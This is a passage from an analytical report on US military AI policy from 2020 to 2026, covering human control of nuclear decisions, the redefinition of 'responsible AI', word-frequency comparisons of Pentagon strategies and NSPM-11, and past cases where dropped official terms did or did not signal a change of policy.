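| October 2024 | Framework issued with NSM-25 | Informing and executing the president's decisions | Apparently rescinded in June 2026 |
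| November 2024 | Statement by Biden and Xi Jinping | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement |
| December 2024 | Fiscal 2025 defense act | Executing the president's decisions | Law, as a statement of policy |
| June 2026 | Senate committee's defense bill | The decision to launch or detonate | Not yet law |

The end of NSM-25 mattered because its framework forbade national security agencies to remove the human from any of these critical steps. That ban apparently lapsed with the memorandum, and the public part of NSPM-11 contains no equivalent.

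The fiscal 2025 act fills part of the gap by making it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. Hegseth can't cancel a statute, but a statement of policy carries no penalties, and this one covers less of the information that reaches the president. The Senate bill would also ban letting AI decide to launch, though it too leaves out earlier steps. Liang notes that the committee didn't adopt Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting.

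If the military let software alone assess whether an attack was under way and send its conclusion straight to the president, the president would still decide, and officers would still carry out the order. That arrangement would have violated the NSM-25 framework, but it may not violate any public rule that now binds the Pentagon. There is no public evidence that anyone plans it, and classified procedures for nuclear command may well forbid it.

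In the February 2023 version of the Political Declaration, the State Department called on governments to "maintain human control and involvement" in nuclear decisions. The version that other states endorsed in November omitted that sentence. Such a gap needs careful reading, because a comparison of those two texts alone would suggest that Washington had given up on the principle within nine months.

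US policy on human control of nuclear weapons did not change when the sentence about it was deleted from the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review remained US policy throughout, and the same administration later wrote the principle into the NSM-25 framework and persuaded Xi Jinping to affirm a narrower form of it. These later texts rule out the possibility that US officials had stopped believing in human control. The sentence was probably deleted because of the declaration's audience, though this is an inference. Most governments that endorsed the declaration have no nuclear weapons, and some may have disliked a sentence that treated nuclear use as a sovereign decision to be managed well.

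Before treating a deletion as a change of policy, analysts should check whether another text imposes the same duty on the same people for the same actions. In 2023 the Pentagon's nuclear policy still contained the full duty, and the declaration it was deleted from had never been binding. In 2026 Trump withdrew a binding prohibition, and the remaining statute covers fewer of the steps leading to a launch. The 2026 repeal is therefore better evidence of a weaker rule than the 2023 deletion, though neither shows that the military has handed a nuclear decision to a machine.

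## Responsible AI and the words that took its place

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy kept the term "responsible AI" but changed its meaning. Under Biden, it referred to the Pentagon's AI ethics principles and the processes for applying them. Hegseth's strategy used it for AI models free from ideological bias and from limits set by the companies that sell them. Trump's NSPM-11, issued in June 2026, omitted the term but restated several of the older concerns in engineering language.

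### What the label covered

The five principles of February 2020 (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) make demands both on the people who use AI and on the systems themselves. The Pathway of June 2022 organized the work of applying them around the six tenets of the 2021 memo. DSIAC's *U.S. Department of Defense Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, a summary from a Pentagon-sponsored information center, lists them by name. In plain terms they cover:

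- Governance: who oversees AI and answers for it.
- Warfighter trust: training and testing that give troops good reason to rely on a system.
- Product and acquisition life cycle: care from design and purchase through to retirement.
- Requirements validation: checks that a system meets a real military need.
- Responsible AI ecosystem: work with industry, universities and allies.
- Workforce: hiring and training people who understand AI.

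Much of this is ordinary management, and an office could satisfy parts of it with a committee and a training course. Officials also presented responsibility as a route to wider use. The full title of *Department's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway Maps the Journey* (2022), an announcement by the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), ends "to a Trusted AI Ecosystem", and troops are more likely to use a system they trust.

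In November 2023 the same office released a Responsible AI Toolkit, a voluntary set of assessments and tools for project teams. Its central assessment, SHIELD, guides a team from setting out the relevant principles and risks to monitoring the system in use. It turned words like "traceable" into tasks like keeping a log.

The Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023), released earlier that month, includes a pyramid with good data at the base, analytics in the middle and "Responsible AI" at the top. It defines responsible AI as the department's approach to designing, building and using AI in line with the ethical principles "while delivering better, faster insights and improved mission outcomes". Speed was already part of the official definition two years before Hegseth rewrote it.

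### The counts

The Pathway and the toolkit are about responsible AI, so counts of the term in them mostly reflect their length. The 2023 strategy is more useful because it covers the same topics as Hegseth's 2026 AI strategy. The table gives hand counts for both strategies and NSPM-11, with approximate rates per 1,000 words in parentheses. The counts include footnotes and appendices but not repeated page headers.

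| Search term | 2023 strategy, about 6,000 words | 2026 AI strategy, about 2,200 words | NSPM-11, about 2,500 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| responsible AI | 8 (1.3) | 1 (0.5) | 0 |
| ethic* | 5 (0.8) | 0 | 0 |
| risk* | 9 (1.5) | 3 (1.4) | 2 (0.8) |
| speed | 10 (1.7) | 4 (1.8) | 0 |
| accelerat* | 9 (1.5) | 24 (10.9) | 4 (1.6) |
| barrier* or blocker* | 5 (0.8) | 5 (2.3) | 1 (0.4) |
| race | 0 | 5 (2.3) | 0 |
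| dominance | 0 | 6 (2.7) | 0 |

The figure for "responsible AI" in 2023 includes one use with "artificial intelligence" spelled out. The NSPM-11 figure for "accelerat*" leaves out one mention of "accelerators", which are computer chips.

If Hegseth's text used "responsible AI" at the 2023 rate, it would contain the phrase about 2.9 times. Under the simple Poisson model, the chance of finding it no more than once is about 21%, so the count alone shows no clear decline. But all eight uses in 2023 refer to the ethics principles or to the work of applying them, and Hegseth's single use does not. If we count only the older sense, his total is zero, and the chance of that is about 5%. Neither figure accounts for clustering, and 5% is borderline, so reading the passage gives better evidence of a change than either calculation.

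### How Hegseth redefined the term

The section on "Responsible AI" in the Department of War's memorandum is one paragraph long. Hegseth titled it as a clarification of the term, adding "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He didn't name the idealists or mention the five principles, the Pathway or the toolkit.

He then demanded that AI models have no ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses" and no usage policies that "may limit lawful military applications". He gave CDAO 90 days, until 9 April, to set benchmarks for model objectivity, which would become a primary criterion in buying AI. He gave the acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into contracts. CDAO also had to bring existing AI policy guidance into line with the memorandum.

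The older principles mostly covered how the Pentagon's own people should behave and what they should check. Both of Hegseth's demands concern the product, so the vendor has to change. A program office could buy a model that met both demands and still use it carelessly without being irresponsible by the paragraph's standards.

Hegseth's first demand resembles the "equitable" principle because both concern bias. That principle targets unintended bias, as when software trained on images from one country misidentifies people in another. Hegseth was worried about bias that a company adds on purpose. The worry is partly practical, since an analyst who asks a factual question needs a straight answer. But companies tune every commercial chatbot to answer in ways they prefer, and the memorandum has no test for when tuning becomes ideological. The benchmarks would have to supply one, and a model could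 pass them and still misidentify people.

In January, Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) correctly reported that the document omits any mention of ethical use, as the count for "ethic*" confirms. The article also lists responsible AI among the "blockers" that Hegseth wanted removed, but it isn't on his own list. That list covers data sharing, permission to connect systems to networks, testing and certification, contracting, hiring, and other policies that slow experiments. It does include testing, though, which is how officials find out whether a system meets the "reliable" principle.

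The older meaning remained in use elsewhere. Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be consistent with the principles and the Pathway. The Department of the Air Force also still listed the Pathway on its public page of AI policies in March 2026, and CDAO still had its 2022 announcement online in July, though a page left online is weak evidence that anyone follows the policy. For much of 2026, officials reviewing weapons probably understood "responsible AI" differently from officials buying chatbots.

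### "Any lawful use"

The memorandum contains only three words of the contract clause, "any lawful use", and no finished standard text appears to be public. The clause's purpose is clear from the preceding sentence in the memorandum. AI companies publish usage policies that forbid certain activities, and a customer who breaks them can lose access. Under the clause, a company could not forbid something that the law allows the military to do.

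Such a clause limits the vendor but doesn't authorize a commander to do anything that Pentagon policy forbids. Directive 3000.09 would still apply to a weapon whose software came with no usage restrictions. The Pentagon's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a contract with a software company can't repeal. Defense One blurs this by presenting the clause as a replacement for a higher standard of "meaningful human control".

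However, the clause removes a second check. If a company bars its model from choosing targets, that restriction still applies when the Deputy Secretary waives the directive's senior review. Without that restriction, the only limits are the law and the military's own rules, which the executive branch can change.

The word "lawful" also leaves open who decides the limits on how AI is used. Nguyen and Horowitz assess NSPM-11 separately in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's former chief responsible AI officer, asks whether those limits are for the AI company, the executive (by its own reading of the law), the courts or Congress to set. In his view, the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over two such limits left this unresolved. Much military activity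 is secret and never reaches a judge, so in practice the Pentagon's own lawyers would usually give the first answer.

### Speed before and after 2025

The rate for "speed" is almost the same in the 2023 and 2026 strategies, and the difference remains small without a 2023 reference to "high-speed processing". Kathleen Hicks, the Deputy Secretary who oversaw the 2023 strategy, spoke of integrating AI "responsibly and at speed" when she released it, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Releases AI Adoption Strategy* (2023).

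Whole phrases are similar too. The 2023 strategy called for measuring deployment in "hours or days, not months or years", and in 2026 Hegseth wanted to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". The 2023 strategy also promised to remove policy barriers, put "outcomes over processes" and encourage staff to "embrace risk", and it concluded that "we cannot afford to wait". A reader could easily mistake these lines for ones written in 2026. Defense One also noted that the two strategies have much in common, including the rapid adoption of commercial models.

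The clearest additions are "race" and "dominance", which don't occur in the 2023 strategy. If the five uses of "race" had been spread at random across the two texts, the chance of all five being in the shorter one would be about 0.1%. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because a text that uses a word once tends to repeat it. Five of the six uses of "dominance" are in the phrase "Military AI Dominance", and the sixth is in a quotation from Trump's executive order of January 2025. Hegseth was repeating the president's vocabulary. He had used the word himself by July 2025, when a memorandum quoted by DefenseScoop called for "domain dominance" in small drones by the end of 2027.

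The 2023 document was subtitled "Accelerating Decision Advantage", while the first heading in the 2026 document is "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". "Decision advantage" described what commanders would be able to do with AI, including understanding the battlefield better and attacking faster and more precisely. "AI dominance" instead makes a lead in the technology the goal.

Officials' proposals for removing "barriers" changed more than the frequency of the word. In 2023 they put removing policy barriers in the same goal as strengthening governance, and expected to reach that goal through consensus. Hegseth later set up a board with authority to waive rules, and told leaders to approach "risk tradeoffs, 'equities', and other subjective questions" as if the country were at war. "Equities" is Washington jargon for the interests that different offices have in a decision, and an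 office that asks for time to protect them is taking part in the consensus-building that the 2023 strategy called for.

Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He told CDAO to measure how quickly the seven flagship projects deployed their work, and to rank a wider group of AI projects "by speed and impact". He ordered measures of usage, effect on missions and model objectivity too, but none expressly about accidents or errors. Managers tend to work toward the figures their superiors check each month, so these orders may matter more than the 24 uses of "accelerate" and related words.

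### From the risk of harm to the risk of delay

The word "risk" appeared at nearly the same rate in both strategies, but it referred to different things. The 2023 strategy linked it to technical vulnerabilities, threats to privacy and civil liberties, and the spread of unintended bias. It also used the word for problems in carrying out the strategy, which could include delay, but it did not name delay as the risk in any of the nine uses.

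They did think speed and safety could support each other, because frequent releases and quick feedback from users would make systems "more stable, secure, ethical, and trustworthy". A team that updates software every week can fix a fault sooner than one that updates it every year. The argument is weaker for a system whose first serious error kills someone, because the feedback comes only after the death. The drafters also promised rigorous testing before wide adoption.

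In his memorandum, Hegseth told Department of War leaders to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Officials are therefore meant to go ahead even when a system may not do what people intend.

Hegseth's ranking has a real argument behind it, since a force that waits for perfect software will never get any, and soldiers can die for lack of a tool that was good enough. But he applied the ranking to every use of AI, and the memorandum makes no exception for systems where errors would be severe. An imperfectly aligned program that drafts travel orders wastes a little time, while one that recommends targets may get civilians killed. The harm from delay varies just as much, so a rule that suited both programs would have to weigh the risks case by case.

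Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September 2026 on defenses against drones comes closer to weighing them. According to ExecutiveGov, commanders should consider the risk of delay "alongside the risk of employing" a counter-drone system. That wording leaves the commander to decide which risk is greater. Delay is also a more concrete danger here than in most office work, because a base still waiting for a jammer may be unable to stop a drone.

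The procedures still favor approval. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force in charge of counter-drone work, but the summary mentions no such requirement for approvals. An official could therefore find it safer to approve a doubtful system than to refuse it. If an office doesn't answer within 30 days, the requester must notify the Secretary's front office. Legal reviews of weapons should take no more than ten days once the reviewers have the information they need.

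Some caution remains. Officials may grant interim approval only when tests indicate low or manageable risk, and a delivery counts as a success only if operators can use the system "lawfully and safely". The department also said the memorandum does not change the existing rules on operational use. Most of the text is about approvals in general, not AI, so it is better evidence of how Hegseth thinks about risk than of how his department handles AI.

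### NSPM-11 and the language of engineering

NSPM-11, which Trump signed between these two memoranda, differs from both in its wording. It does not contain "speed", "race" or "dominance", and it uses "accelerat*" at about the same rate as the 2023 strategy. Trump promised to "responsibly accelerate" the use of AI, much as Hicks had written of "responsibly and rapidly" realizing its promise. His goal of an "enduring AI advantage" resembles the 2023 strategy's "enduring decision advantage". Even his order to eliminate barriers applies only to "unnecessary" ones, which implies that some are worth keeping.

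He didn't define "responsibly". The content is in the policy section, which the White House organized under four pillars:

- Adoption: agencies must find uses for AI and give their staff the most advanced models "without delay".
- Adaptation: they should draw on commercial and open-source technology from many suppliers, and build their own where security or the mission requires it.
- Assurance: systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test them.
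- Accountability: agencies must not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads answer for this.

Unlike the January strategy, the memorandum has definitions for the four qualities under assurance. Two of them are close to principles from 2020.

| Term | Definition in brief | Nearest 2020 principle | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | Reliable | The principle also calls for well-defined uses and lifelong testing |
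| Robustness | Keeps up its performance in varied conditions, including unintended ones | Reliable | The principle covers only defined uses |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behavior to pursue set objectives | None | Places no limit on the objectives |
| Controllability | People can monitor it and take corrective action | Governable | The principle expressly includes switching the system off |

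Robustness is a stricter requirement than the 2020 wording. A drone's vision software might work well in the clear desert air its designers expected but fail in snow. Under the older principle, the designers could say that snow was outside the software's defined use. A robust system would have to keep working in snow, or at least not fail completely.

Steerability doesn't make a system ethical, since a perfectly steerable system would pursue a bad objective as readily as a good one. The accountability pillar therefore matters, but it lists only obligations about speech, bias, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. It doesn't list harm to foreign civilians, though Trump wrote elsewhere in the memorandum that AI can help reduce such harm, and the law of war applies regardless. No term clearly replaces "traceable", and nothing in the memorandum requires the relevant staff to understand how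 a system reached its answer.

The assurance pillar also carries over part of Hegseth's redefinition. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially alter a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The concern in January was a vendor's written rules, and by June it also included a vendor's technical ability to turn the product off. "Assurance" in NSPM-11 therefore means both that the system works and that the vendor can't disable or change it without approval, so coding every use of the word as a safety measure would exaggerate the return of caution.

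None of the four definitions includes a threshold. A system is reliable if it performs "as required", but someone else has to specify the requirement. Trump gave defense and intelligence officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard testing methods for review, and called for a test range if money was available. The order provides for publication only "where appropriate", so the methods may stay partly secret.

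### Three readings of NSPM-11

Commentators disagree about the memorandum partly because they compare it with different texts. EPIC, the privacy group, compares it with Biden's NSM-25 and finds protections missing. Michael Klare compares it mainly with Trump's own directives of 2025 and finds it more cautious. Michael Horowitz, the former official who led the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, compares it with Biden-era policy on military AI and finds the approach much the same.

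EPIC is right that much was lost with NSM-25. Its companion framework prohibited some uses of AI, marked others as high-impact and set minimum practices for managing their risks. NSPM-11 has no such list. But Trump also ordered a governance policy and told its drafters to keep it close, where appropriate, to the rules the budget office issued for civilian agencies in April 2025. Those rules require testing before use, impact assessments and human oversight for high-impact AI. The new policy could restore much of the old framework or very little of it.

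EPIC also objects to the phrase "American citizens", because many noncitizens in the United States have constitutional rights. The phrase occurs twice in the accountability pillar, in passages about privacy and civil liberties. But the same paragraph requires AI use to respect constitutional protections without limiting them to citizens, and its ban on unlawful surveillance isn't limited to citizens either. The drafting is careless at best, and an agency lawyer could exploit it, but a memorandum can't remove a constitutional right. EPIC's claim that most of the text conflicts with civil liberties is harder to support, because most of it deals with procurement, computing power, hiring and security.

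Nguyen and Horowitz are more favorable in their pieces for the Council on Foreign Relations. Nguyen calls the memorandum "neither deregulation nor acceleration", which is hard to reconcile with a policy section that opens with a promise to accelerate. Nguyen's view that speed and safeguards are joint requirements fits the text well, since adoption and assurance are both binding on agencies. But the memorandum has no rule for when the two conflict, as they will if a new model arrives before anyone has finished testing it. Nguyen also calls the assurance standard "precise", but only its definitions are precise, not its requirements for how well a system must perform.

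Horowitz sees "more continuity than change", and points to the human chain of command and commanders' responsibility. The wording supports him more on accountability than on restrictions, because the prohibited uses in Biden's framework have no public replacement. He also attributes to NSPM-11 the complaint that Biden's memorandum "burdened American AI adoption". Those words aren't in NSPM-11, although Trump does complain there of "undue bureaucracy" under previous administrations. Horowitz himself questions whether people will trust this White House to carry the policy out.

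Klare cites the testing requirement as evidence of a more cautious stance. He quotes it as beginning "To protect American warfighters", followed by an ellipsis and the passage on testing. In the original, those words introduce the ban on vendors disabling military systems, and testing comes in the next sentence, after "In addition". The omission makes a clause about control over companies look like one about safety. His main point still holds, because the original does make testing mandatory, whereas in January Hegseth had mentioned testing only as a place to look for blockers.

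But Klare overstates how new the requirement is when he calls it a departure from earlier guidance. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which he cites for its language about a race, also recommended research on making AI controllable and robust, and better ways of evaluating it. Trump's officials were using both vocabularies a year before NSPM-11, and the January strategy used only one of them.

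## What earlier deletions of official terms did and did not predict

Officials can change either a term or the practice behind it without changing the other. Trump dropped the label "responsible AI" but kept some of the older checks, while Hegseth kept the label but changed its meaning. The table lists the possible combinations.

| | Practice kept | Practice dropped |
|---|---|---|
| **Term kept** | Continuity | Decoupling: the words stay in formal statements while the work lapses |
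| **Term dropped** | A signal to an audience, a settled rule that nobody needs to restate, or the same work under another name | A real change of policy |

Decoupling is a gap between an organization's formal statements and its daily work. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), the classic sociological account, argues that organizations adopt the structures outsiders expect because doing so brings legitimacy and resources, then let staff work in ways that don't match those structures. For example, an agency could publish AI ethics principles and appoint an ethics officer but never let that officer stop a project, even though a search of its documents would find every expected term.

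Officials may drop a term mainly because of who will read the document, which is probably why the State Department deleted the sentence on nuclear weapons from the Political Declaration in 2023. A rule can also become so familiar that nobody repeats it, just as a hospital's five-year strategy may not mention that surgeons wash their hands. Staff sometimes rename their work to protect it from a new boss. Otherwise, officials drop the word because they have ended the practice or intend to.

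How much a deletion reveals depends on how often officials would make it anyway. In terms of odds:

odds after the deletion = odds before × (chance of deletion if the practice ended ÷ chance of deletion if it continued)

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a one in five chance that officials have ended a practice, then learns that they have dropped the term for it. If officials drop the term in 80% of cases where they end a practice and 40% of cases where they continue it, a deletion is twice as likely when the practice has ended. This ratio of 2 raises the odds from 1:4 to 1:2, or a one in three chance. The 80% and 40% figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for defense strategies. Past deletions with known outcomes can at least suggest what makes the ratio larger or smaller.

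### "Climate change" and the 2018 defense strategy

On 18 December 2017 Trump removed climate change from the threats listed in his National Security Strategy, as Colvin (2017) reported in *Under Trump, climate change not a national security threat*. A month later, Defense Secretary Jim Mattis released an 11-page summary of the National Defense Strategy, in which HuffPost found no use of "climate", "warming" or "sea levels". All 22 uses of "environment" referred to the strategic or security landscape, so counting that word would have overstated the document's attention to nature.

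This was a real deletion, since the Bush administration's 2008 defense strategy had mentioned the need to "tackle climate change", according to HuffPost's *Trump Decides Climate Change Is No Longer A National Security Threat*. AFP's *Pentagon strategy drops climate change as a security threat* (2018) called the omission unsurprising because Trump had described climate change as a hoax.

But Trump had also just signed a defense act that named climate change a threat to national security (Scientific American, *Trump Drops Climate Threats from National Security Strategy*). In the same act, Congress ordered the Pentagon to report on vulnerabilities "resulting from climate change over the next 20 years" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon warns Congress that climate change is a ‘national security’ risk*, 2019). Mattis himself had told senators that climate change was affecting stability where American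 troops operated. When his strategy came out, New Security Beat (2018) predicted that the Pentagon would keep preparing for climate change anyway, citing the new law and a 2014 policy paper on adaptation.

The prediction was largely right. In January 2019 the Department of Defense (2019) sent Congress a report that opened by calling the effects of a changing climate "a national security issue". The 2018 strategy had left climate out, but the report used the strategy's own vocabulary to bring it back, presenting climate as part of achieving the strategy's goals, the first of which was to "build a more lethal force". About two-thirds of the 79 installations reviewed were vulnerable to flooding, more than half to drought and about half to wildfire (Bloomberg, 2019).

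This report is also the main evidence of what the Pentagon failed to do. According to Just Security, Congress had asked for the ten most vulnerable installations in each service and an overview of what it might cost to keep them working. Just Security criticized the Pentagon for leaving out analysis that the law required. Three House Democrats, including the chairman of the Armed Services Committee, told the Pentagon to redo the report by 1 April 2019 (Glass, 2019).

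The Pentagon's climate work had gaps while the term was still in official use, so the deletion may not explain the thin report. In December 2017, the week before Trump's strategy appeared, GAO faulted the Pentagon for exempting dozens of bases from a climate vulnerability assessment. The case is also weak evidence about voluntary programs, because Congress had ordered the work that most clearly continued.

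### Federal environmental websites, 2016 to 2020

The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, a group of researchers and volunteers, began tracking federal websites around the time Trump first took office. In *Visualizing changes to US federal environmental agency websites, 2016–2020* (Nost, Gehrke and colleagues, 2021), members compared pages from the first half of 2016 with the same pages in the first half of 2020. Of the 40,378 web addresses they started with, 9,144 had archived copies from both periods and met a few other conditions, and the final analysis covered 8,813. Software counted 13 terms on each page, skipping menus and footers to avoid counting repeated text.

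Use of "climate change" fell by an estimated 38%. The figure counts both edits to sentences and the removal of whole pages, most notably the climate section of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) website, which was taken down in April 2017. It covers only pages that the group had chosen to monitor and that existed in 2016, so it misses newer pages, including ones on which the administration promoted its preferred terms.

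Nost and colleagues chose early 2016 as the starting point because some officials began avoiding the term "climate change" immediately after the election, while Obama was still president. The EPA's Climate Ready Water Utilities program, for instance, became Creating Resilient Water Utilities. Of the 186 pages that had used both "climate change" and "resilience", about 40 used "climate change" less and "resilience" more by 2020. But 89 used both terms less, so substitution explains only part of the decline.

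Term counts sometimes moved in the opposite direction from policy. "Climate change" became more common in the Federal Register, where agencies publish proposed rules, because officials had to cite the climate rules they wanted to repeal. "Hydraulic fracturing" became less common on the sites of cabinet-level agencies largely because the EPA shortened the names of links on one page, from "Hydraulic Fracturing Study Fact Sheets" to "Fact Sheets". The National Park Service took down climate plans for 92 parks in 2017, which alarmed scientists, but restored them after making the files accessible to people with disabilities.

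Other removals did come before a change of policy. The EPA took down its sites on the Clean Power Plan and the Clean Water Rule well before it gave formal notice that it meant to repeal the two rules, and more than two years before either repeal became official. Someone watching those pages would have had early warning of the repeals. At the Department of Agriculture, by contrast, climate research continued and stayed on obscure pages while officials kept it out of news releases.

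The paper also cites a 2018 survey in which 31% of respondents at the EPA and 26% at the Interior Department agreed that they avoided working on climate change or using the term. An analyst needs to separate these two behaviors, but a scientist who abandoned a project and one who only renamed it could both have answered yes.

Nost and colleagues write that they did not try to explain what caused the changes, but they describe the pattern as consistent with an effort to shape what the public believes. This is a weak test, because they interpret deletions on prominent pages that way on the grounds that more people see them, and deletions on obscure pages that way on the grounds that they could be part of a thorough purge. Publicity from their group, EDGI, makes a stronger claim. *Climate Silence and the Trump Administration’s Censorship of Federal Environmental Agency Websites* describes "unprecedented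 steps to censor" climate information. The removal of the EPA's climate section supports that description better than the 38% figure does, since the figure includes changes with many causes.

### Flagged words and research grants in 2025

In 2025 federal agencies used lists of words to decide which research grants to cancel. That June, a judge noted that agencies had admitted flagging grants through keyword searches or titles while claiming to have decided each case individually (*Thakur v. Trump*, US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). By then they had terminated $324 million in grants to the University of California. In July 2026, according to Duke Law's *Thakur v. Trump*, the government acknowledged that the terminations were not based on individual findings of misconduct or poor performance.

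The Pentagon was one of these agencies. Higher Ed Dive found in the court documents that its list included "climate change", "decarbonization" and "pollution control". It and four other agencies admitted choosing grants that "expressed, or were presumed to express, viewpoints disfavored by the Administration", according to *Thakur v. Trump Litigation* by Farella Braun + Martel, which represents the plaintiffs. In 2018 the Pentagon had left "climate change" out of a strategy but kept working on the subject. In 2025 its officials were using the term to find research to stop.

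The best numbers come from the National Science Foundation (NSF). The Urban Institute, a think tank, found that nearly 90% of the grants NSF had cancelled by July 2025 contained words related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), such as "diverse" or "equitable" (also reported by the public radio station KAZU, 2025). About 50% of the grants NSF kept also contained such words, according to the conservative news site Campus Reform's *NSF cancels $1.1B in grants, most tied to DEI programs*. Since NSF had cancelled about 4% of its active projects, these figures imply that it had cancelled roughly 7% of the grants with such words and under 1% of those without them. Grants with these words were much more likely to be cancelled, but about 93% of them had survived.

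The searches also flagged research that had little to do with their purpose. NSF cancelled a $786,285 grant for training teachers to study urban heat with their students. Senator Ted Cruz had criticized the grant in a 2024 report for its focus on "climate justice", although the program was open to any classroom (Education Week, 2025). A study of "diverse" immune cells in the retina also lost its funding, though Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* notes that the reason was unclear.

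The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, cancelled some grants and had others reworded. In guidance of March 2025, it instructed staff to ask for new text with "the DEI language removed" when a project contained such language but did not support DEI activities. Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Still funded, no longer counted*, followed the projects that continued. Of 5,461 whose summaries had contained flagged terms, 39.7% contained none of them a year later, compared with 0.08% in the previous year.

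NIH sorts its spending into categories with software that reads these texts, so the edits changed its statistics too. Among continuing projects in the minority health research category, 99.4% of those with unchanged summaries stayed in it. Only 15.7% stayed if their summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic group, although all of these projects were still funded. Reviewers who could not see which projects had lost the category judged that 42 of 50 randomly chosen projects had met its definition the year before.

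The effect on the research itself is less clear. Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects where the new summary had dropped a group's name, and found that 49 had rewritten an aim or another part of the study concerning that group. Clinical trials linked to the projects changed less. Researchers started new trials that named the group at almost the same rate whether the summary had dropped the name (6.4%) or stayed the same (6.2%). They removed the group from the entry criteria of existing trials more often when the summary had dropped the name (7 of 45 cases) than when it had stayed the same (5 of 105), but with numbers this small, the difference could be due to chance. Trials also take years, so a real change might not show up yet.

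NIH often ended grants for research on sexual and gender minorities outright. Xie and colleagues found that 46.7% of awards naming these groups had a recorded termination at some point, compared with 4.8% of all awards. A large gap remained after they adjusted for the number of flagged terms. This suggests that officials objected to the subject and that different wording would not have saved many of these projects. By March 2026, most of the terminated awards were on a list of possible reinstatements.

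Researchers can also change what they write and study without being ordered to. In 2003, after members of Congress attacked NIH grants on sexual behavior, the agency reviewed the grants and rescinded none. About half of the researchers who answered a later survey had still removed "red flag" words from new proposals, and 17% had dropped studies.

*Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) found something similar among economists after the 2025 word lists became public. It compared papers from American universities that depend more on federal money with papers from those that depend less. The share of papers using flagged words in discussions of gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points more at the more dependent universities. About half of this drop came from papers whose main question was about one of those subjects, so the economists were changing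 more than their vocabulary. Counting flagged words regardless of their meaning showed no such drop.

### What made a deletion informative

These cases are too few to support a general rule, and they are well known partly because someone noticed the deletion and objected. Researchers rarely study terms that disappeared without consequence. Even so, four features help explain why the outcomes differed.

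A binding text can keep a practice going after a strategy drops the word for it, so it is the first thing to look for. The 2018 defense strategy was not legally binding, but Congress had already used the term "climate change" in a statute that imposed a reporting duty. For the same reason, Trump's repeal of NSM-25 is stronger evidence of a change in practice than the absence of a phrase from Hegseth's AI strategy, and a change to Directive 3000.09 would be stronger evidence still.

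An order to conform is a good predictor of whether the wording of other documents will change, but a poorer predictor of whether the work will stop. At NIH, where staff had written instructions, flagged terms disappeared from four in ten summaries within a year, but those projects kept their funding. Hegseth gave such an order about existing AI guidance. If older phrases now disappear from that guidance, analysts should treat this mainly as the result of his single decision, and look separately at what the offices do.

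In 2025, wording affected practice most directly through funding, but the effect depended on what officials demanded in return for the money. Researchers who could keep a grant by editing its summary generally went on working. If an agency cancelled a grant because of a word, the researchers lost the means to continue unless a court stepped in. Staffing also matters, because a principle has little effect if nobody has the job of applying it. Budgets sorted by keyword are poor evidence of whether practice changed, since the Pentagon's total spending on projects described as "responsible AI" could fall simply because managers had renamed them.

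Several deletions are stronger evidence of a policy change than one, provided that they don't all follow from the same choice. Trump and Mattis dropped climate change from two strategies within about a month, and the Pentagon still reported on it a year later. Both strategies came from the same administration and served similar purposes, so the second deletion added little evidence. At the EPA, by contrast, officials removed web pages and also went through the legal process of repealing the rules those pages explained. The equivalent for military AI would be deleting "human judgment" from the revised directive, the training that operators must complete and the tests that a weapon must pass.

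## Comparing the words with what the Pentagon did

The Pentagon publishes little about weapon reviews or operations, so outsiders can't easily check whether its practice has changed along with its wording. But six kinds of evidence are at least partly public.

| Sign of practice | Expected if caution really weakened | Expected if mainly the words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The Pentagon refuses or removes vendors' limits on use | Vendors' limits stay in signed contracts |
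| Staff and budgets of oversight offices | Posts stay empty and budgets fall | People still do the work, under any title |
| Weapon reviews and waivers | More waivers, or fewer reviews per new weapon | Reviews keep pace with new weapons |
| Testing rules | Fewer required tests, or too few people to check them | The same tests under other names |
| Incident reports | More failures, or nobody recording them | Steady or falling rates, with full reporting |
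| Use in operations | Software starts attacks with less human checking | People make the same decisions with as much time as before |

Each of these signs can mislead. A general hiring freeze can empty an AI oversight office even if nobody meant to weaken oversight, and reported accidents may rise just because more people report them. Dates also matter, since nothing Hegseth wrote in January 2026 can have caused a staff cut in 2025.

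### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use" language in AI contracts met open resistance within weeks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon then sought changes that, as Liang reports, would have removed safeguards against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, and Anthropic refused.

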